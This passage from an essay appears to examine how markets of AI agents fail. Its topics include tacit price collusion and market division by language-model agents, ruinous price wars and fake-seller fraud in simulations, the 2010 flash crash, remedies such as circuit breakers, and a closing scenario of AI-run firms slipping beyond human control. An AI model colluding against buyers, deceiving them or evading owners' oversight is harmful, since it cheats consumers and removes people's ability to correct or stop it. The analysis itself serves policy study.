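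Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war, which may help explain why this happened. To test whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early point in each run, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. Prices rose substantially. Avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation, though, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned them.

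The experiment dates from the winter of 2023–24, and Fish and colleagues have since found similar results with GPT-5.2. Firms run by language models can also avoid competition by dividing up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms with a lasting memory did this by each specialising in certain goods, without exchanging messages.

Such behaviour is hard to prosecute. As Calvano and colleagues note, competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, and these agents never made one.

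### The same model at two prices

Newer experiments suggest that what an agent can see may matter more than which model it runs on. *How language model agents reshape price competition* used a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Theory predicts that the price will fall almost to cost in such a market, and it mostly did when pairs of ordinary learning programs competed.

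Language-model agents did so only in some configurations. In one, each agent set a new price every period after reading the full record of past prices, including its rival's. Buyers kept only 15 percent of the gains from trade, and sellers took the rest. In another, each agent saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 periods it set a probability for each possible price, and a program drew the actual prices from those probabilities. Buyers kept 95 percent of the gains in that configuration.

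To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time, in a market with slightly different products. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when agents chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the markup over the competitive price, as did replacing the full record with a summary. Each variant had only five runs, and some results varied widely, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

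Hiding prices doesn't reliably stop agents from keeping them high. In one run, one agent saw everything and the other couldn't see its rival's price. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable as long as it stayed just below the first, and it took 71 percent of the profit in the last third of the run. Both agents' prices stayed well above the competitive level.

However, a seller that keeps undercutting its rivals can bring prices down. When a learning program kept its price one or two steps below the language model's, the language model stopped charging a high price after about 200 periods, and both prices fell. Tacit collusion therefore fails, like the switch to a shared file format, when too few agents take part, though here buyers benefit from the failure.

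### When buyers hold back

Buyers can collude too, by keeping their bids low. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this with agents built on Gemini Pro, using the Kelly mechanism, in which agents bid for shares of a fixed resource such as network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share in proportion to it.

Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 dollars to each of two agents. If both bid 50 cents, each gets half and gains 50 cents after paying its bid, and neither can do better by changing only its own bid. If both bid 10 cents, each still gets half but gains 90 cents. However, an agent that expects the other to bid 10 cents could cheat by bidding about 35 cents, and would then gain about $1.21.

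Agents told to consider only the current round reached the equilibrium of 50 cents. A different prompt explained that everyone gains when all bids fall, suggested a low bid as a signal, and recommended punishing a rival that took advantage. With this prompt, the agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best result for the two of them. The test shows that agents can carry out such a plan without talking to each other, which is less surprising than if they had thought of it themselves. Agents told only to maximise their gains over many rounds changed their bids very slowly.

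The second game was a version of Cournot competition in which the agents were in effect buyers. Each chose how much to buy, and the price rose with the total. Two agents began by buying 5 units each, the equilibrium quantity. One cut back to 4, the other followed, and by round five both had reached 3.75, which maximises their joint gain. When the researchers made one agent buy more, the other retaliated, then resumed cooperating once the first had cut back. Cooperation broke down in the last two rounds, when there was little left to gain from it.

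Yao and colleagues count only the bidders' gains when they call the low-bid outcome socially optimal. In the Kelly example, the owner of the resource earns 20 cents instead of a dollar. The agents still get the same shares, so nothing is wasted at first. But a data centre owner who sees such prices will conclude that nobody needs more machines.

Colluding this way may be harder in large populations, because an agent in a market with 1,000 buyers usually sees the price and little else. When agents saw only the total of everyone's actions, they behaved somewhat erratically, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their own payoffs.

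### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

In a crash, agents move together much faster and usually all lose. The best-documented case among automated traders is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which the US regulators CFTC and SEC investigated in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

A mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Every minute, the program was set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

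That rule makes sense if high volume means many buyers. But some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs often hold a contract for less than a second. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash*, they absorbed some of the selling at first and then began to sell aggressively. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute because traders are passing the same contracts around, a 9 percent rule raises sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute even though there are no new long-term buyers.

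FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for the worst moments. In about 15 seconds, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Mother Jones (2010) quotes other figures from the report that show how few real buyers there were. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors looking to reduce their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those looking to add to theirs bought only about 50,000. The price fell more than 5 percent in the last four and a half minutes.

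The crash could happen without any of these traders wanting it. The fund was protecting itself against losses on its shares, and the fast traders were trading much as they had on the three previous days. Their strategies were harmless as long as somebody else was willing to hold the contracts.

### Price wars that ruin the sellers

Language-model agents have produced a different kind of crash in simulation. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers came each day, and each bought from the cheapest of a few randomly chosen firms. A firm whose cash fell below zero left the market for good.

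The table gives the results when all firms ran on the same model and customers compared three of them.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

With Gemini and GPT, the firms undercut each other until most of them failed, and the survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. Each figure comes from three runs with 15 firms in total, so a bankruptcy rate of 87 percent means 13 firms failed.

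The simulation seems to make bankruptcy rather easy. Under the paper's formula, a tax takes 5 percent of a firm's cash every day. A firm that starts with 500 dollars and sells nothing would go bankrupt after 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax. Real firms that lose a price war can usually hold out for longer or borrow.

The proposed remedy is a "stabilizing firm", an agent instructed never to sell below cost or follow competitors' price cuts. When each customer looked at only one firm, having three stabilizing firms out of five kept bankruptcies at or below 20 percent for every model. The remedy mostly failed when customers compared three firms. With three stabilizing firms, more than 80 percent of the GPT firms went bankrupt, compared with 67 percent without any. This result contradicts Karten and colleagues' claim that stabilizing firms reduce bankruptcies across all models.

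When customers compared all five firms, more than 65 percent of firms went bankrupt, even though all five had the stabilizing instructions. A plausible explanation is that the cheapest firm won every customer while the others held their prices and slowly ran out of money. Selling below cost is an unlikely cause, given those instructions.

With Gemini, bankruptcies fell to 7 percent when customers compared three firms and all five sellers were stabilizing firms, which were told not to join a price war. But a cartel would give its members a similar instruction. In the stable markets, prices were 1.45 to 2.69 times the unit cost. Such a rule can prevent useful competition as well as ruinous competition, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of the sellers' costs.

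Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market healthy. Before this training, none of the untrained competitors in its markets survived; afterward, 68 percent did. The trained model also scored higher than 19 others on the paper's combined measure of stability, honesty, welfare and profit. But its training used the same simulation and rewarded the same kinds of goals, so its lead is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

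### One seller behind many names

The second market in *Agent Bazaar* has the opposite problem, because the sellers look independent but aren't. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers, and a single fraudster controls up to nine of the sellers. These sellers' cars are all in poor condition, but the descriptions, each written in a different style, claim they are in better condition. Buyers rate sellers after a purchase. When one of the fraudster's seller identities drops below a rating of 0.3, the fraudster replaces it with a new one that starts at 0.8.

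With three false sellers, the fraudster took less than 5 percent of all revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17 percent, even though three quarters of the sellers were false, so the buyers were fairly good at avoiding bad cars. But they didn't use the ratings systematically, though these were near perfect for honest sellers and fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 for false ones. In a market with six false sellers, telling the buyers to compare price, description and rating cut the fraudster's share by about 30 percent.

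Buyers also bought less overall, with bids falling from about ten per round with three false sellers to six with nine. Buyers may have become more cautious, but there was also less worth buying, because nine false sellers left only three honest ones.

The researchers deliberately wrote this fraud into the simulation, but buyers can be misled in the same way when nobody intends it. A buyer often relies on sellers being independent. If eight sellers all describe poor cars as good, a buyer who takes them for eight separate opinions will be badly misled. The same can happen when eight honest agents run on one model.

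### When agents share their mistakes

Hayek's argument relies on many people who each know something different. Their individual mistakes do little harm because one person's excessive optimism cancels another's pessimism. This works less well the more closely their mistakes are related.

Suppose n agents each estimate what a machine-hour will be worth tomorrow. Their errors all have the same variance s, and the correlation between any two errors is r. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of n variances of size s and n(n − 1) covariances of size rs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

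variance of the average = s(r + (1 − r)/n)

The second term shrinks as the population grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. The table shows the result for 1,000 agents whose individual estimates are typically wrong by 1 dollar.

| Correlation r | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average | Independent agents that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001s | 3 cents | 1,000 |
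| 0.01 | 0.011s | 10 cents | 91 |
| 0.1 | 0.101s | 32 cents | 10 |
| 0.5 | about 0.5s | 71 cents | 2 |

If the correlation between agents is 0.5, a thousand agents are no better than two independent ones, and a million are hardly any better than that. Even at a correlation of 0.01, a thousand agents are only as good as about a hundred independent ones.

The true correlation will vary with the task. Copies of one model that know different things about their own jobs may make fairly independent errors about those jobs. They are more likely to err together when they all rely on the same news or training, such as when predicting next week's price. Using models from several developers helps only if the models have different weaknesses. In *MarketBench*, all six models, from three companies, underestimated how many tokens they would use.

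In the outage, the 250 archive agents waited because they expected a price of 2 dollars in the evening. If they all run on one model, they may also return in the same minute. If only 200 machines are free then, the agents will push the price above 2 dollars, and the forecast will be wrong because they all acted on it. Agents with varied forecasts would have returned at different times during the night.

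Similar reasoning hurts a population of agents when it has to guess a price, but helps it agree on a convention. If the archive agents had to pick one of two equally good file formats without talking, copies of one model would be quite likely to pick the same one.

### Reading too much into a price

Agents can also copy each other's mistakes through prices. In an article for VoxEU, the economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi use Hayek's own argument to challenge his conclusion. If prices carry useful information, people have a reason to interpret price changes and act on them before others do, which can make prices less stable.

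Hayek's tin users respond to a higher price by using less tin. A trader may instead assume that somebody well informed is buying and stock up before the price rises further. These purchases raise the price, which the next trader takes as more evidence of scarcity. Each trader acts sensibly on what it can see, but most of the rise may come from traders reacting to one another's purchases. Borrowed money makes price falls worse, because a small fall can force borrowers to sell, which pushes the price down further.

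A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of this response. Suppose that every dollar of price rise leads to enough hoarding to add another h dollars. A shortage that would have raised the price by 1 dollar then raises it by

1 + h + h² + … = 1/(1 − h) dollars

The price rises by 2 dollars when h is 0.5 and by 10 dollars when h is 0.9. If h reaches 1, the price climbs until the buyers run out of money. Agents can't store machine-hours, but they can still hoard them by booking next week's hours today. If every agent runs on the same model and draws the same conclusion from a price rise, h is likely to be higher than in a population where some agents see a reason to sell.

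Bowles, Kirman and Sethi don't reject Hayek's account of prices as messages, but they dispute his belief that it is enough to justify leaving markets alone. He assumed that traders seeking profit would steady prices on average. A binding budget limits how much an agent can hoard, but somebody has to choose that budget before the agents start competing.

### Pausing the market or trading in batches

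According to the official report quoted by Mother Jones, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the falling E-mini contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Prices steadied soon after trading resumed. A rule that halts trading when prices move too far or too fast is called a circuit breaker. It has to be automatic because people can't diagnose a crash while it is happening. Regulators released preliminary findings on this crash on 18 May and their full findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

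A circuit breaker causes no delay on a normal day, but it pauses trading in a real shortage as well as in a false alarm. In the outage, where the price had to rise, a five-second pause after each of its two steps would have lengthened the fast agents' adjustment from four seconds to 14. That delay is small, but if the exchange had halted for the whole hour and handed out machines at random at the old price, the agents would have lost about 16 percent of the machines' value, as they did under the fixed price.

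A pause also helps only if it brings in traders who judge the price differently. In 2010, the five-second pause let investors who had their own reasons to buy notice that the contracts were cheap. A thousand copies of one model may read the same price history during a pause and then place the same orders. An exchange for AI agents might therefore need longer pauses, or some traders that run on other models.

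Batch auctions clear orders at fixed intervals, which slows the market down a little all the time. All orders in a batch trade at one price, so being a millionth of a second faster than a rival brings almost no advantage. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that financial exchanges hold these auctions, for example every tenth of a second. An order would then wait a twentieth of a second on average, which hardly matters to a language model that takes two seconds to decide. Even one-second batches would add an average of only half a second.

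With one-second batches, the fast traders of 2010 could have passed a contract along at most about 15 times in the worst 15 seconds. Volume would probably have been lower, and the fund's program would have sold more slowly. But investors still wanted to sell 30,000 more contracts than other investors wanted to buy, and a batch auction would have cleared those contracts at a lower price. Batch auctions remove the race between traders, but they can't add buyers or make a thousand similar forecasts differ.

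### The production web

Some harmful changes are too slow to trigger a circuit breaker. In the 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that gradually hand their management over to AI systems. Companies that automate grow faster, so the others automate too. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast and in ways too complex for boards and regulators to follow. Critch calls the result a production web. Every company in it seems to be doing well, but the web uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people are sure of the danger, they depend on the web too much to switch it off.

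No company in the story aims at this outcome, and the web needn't be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. Critch argues that the process would continue if any one participant were removed. If owners stop their company, a competitor takes over its customers. Making each AI system obey its owner would then leave much of the problem unsolved, since the systems in the story may be doing what their owners asked.

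One reply is that people can still stop such companies. Every company has owners who can replace its management, whether or not the management is AI. It also needs money, and a few firms can freeze an account within moments, as the payment systems for agents show. Governments can tax or forbid the use of water, or close a plant. Even a company that sells only to other machines depends on people for its revenue, because at present the chain of payments ends with people who want something.

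These constraints are real, so Critch has to explain how all of them fail. He says they weaken gradually. Owners may like the dividends without understanding what their company does, and officials may hesitate to close suppliers that a city relies on. I expect budgets to be the weakest constraint in the long run, because companies that trade profitably with each other can build up their own money. Law seems the strongest, since it can bind every company at once.

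The owners are in a similar position to the agents in the labelling example. All of them might be better off if every company slowed down, but an owner who slows down alone loses business and changes nothing. None of them can learn from prices when to start slowing down. They would need an assurance contract or a law, and for either one, people would have to agree on what to protect while they can still enforce it.
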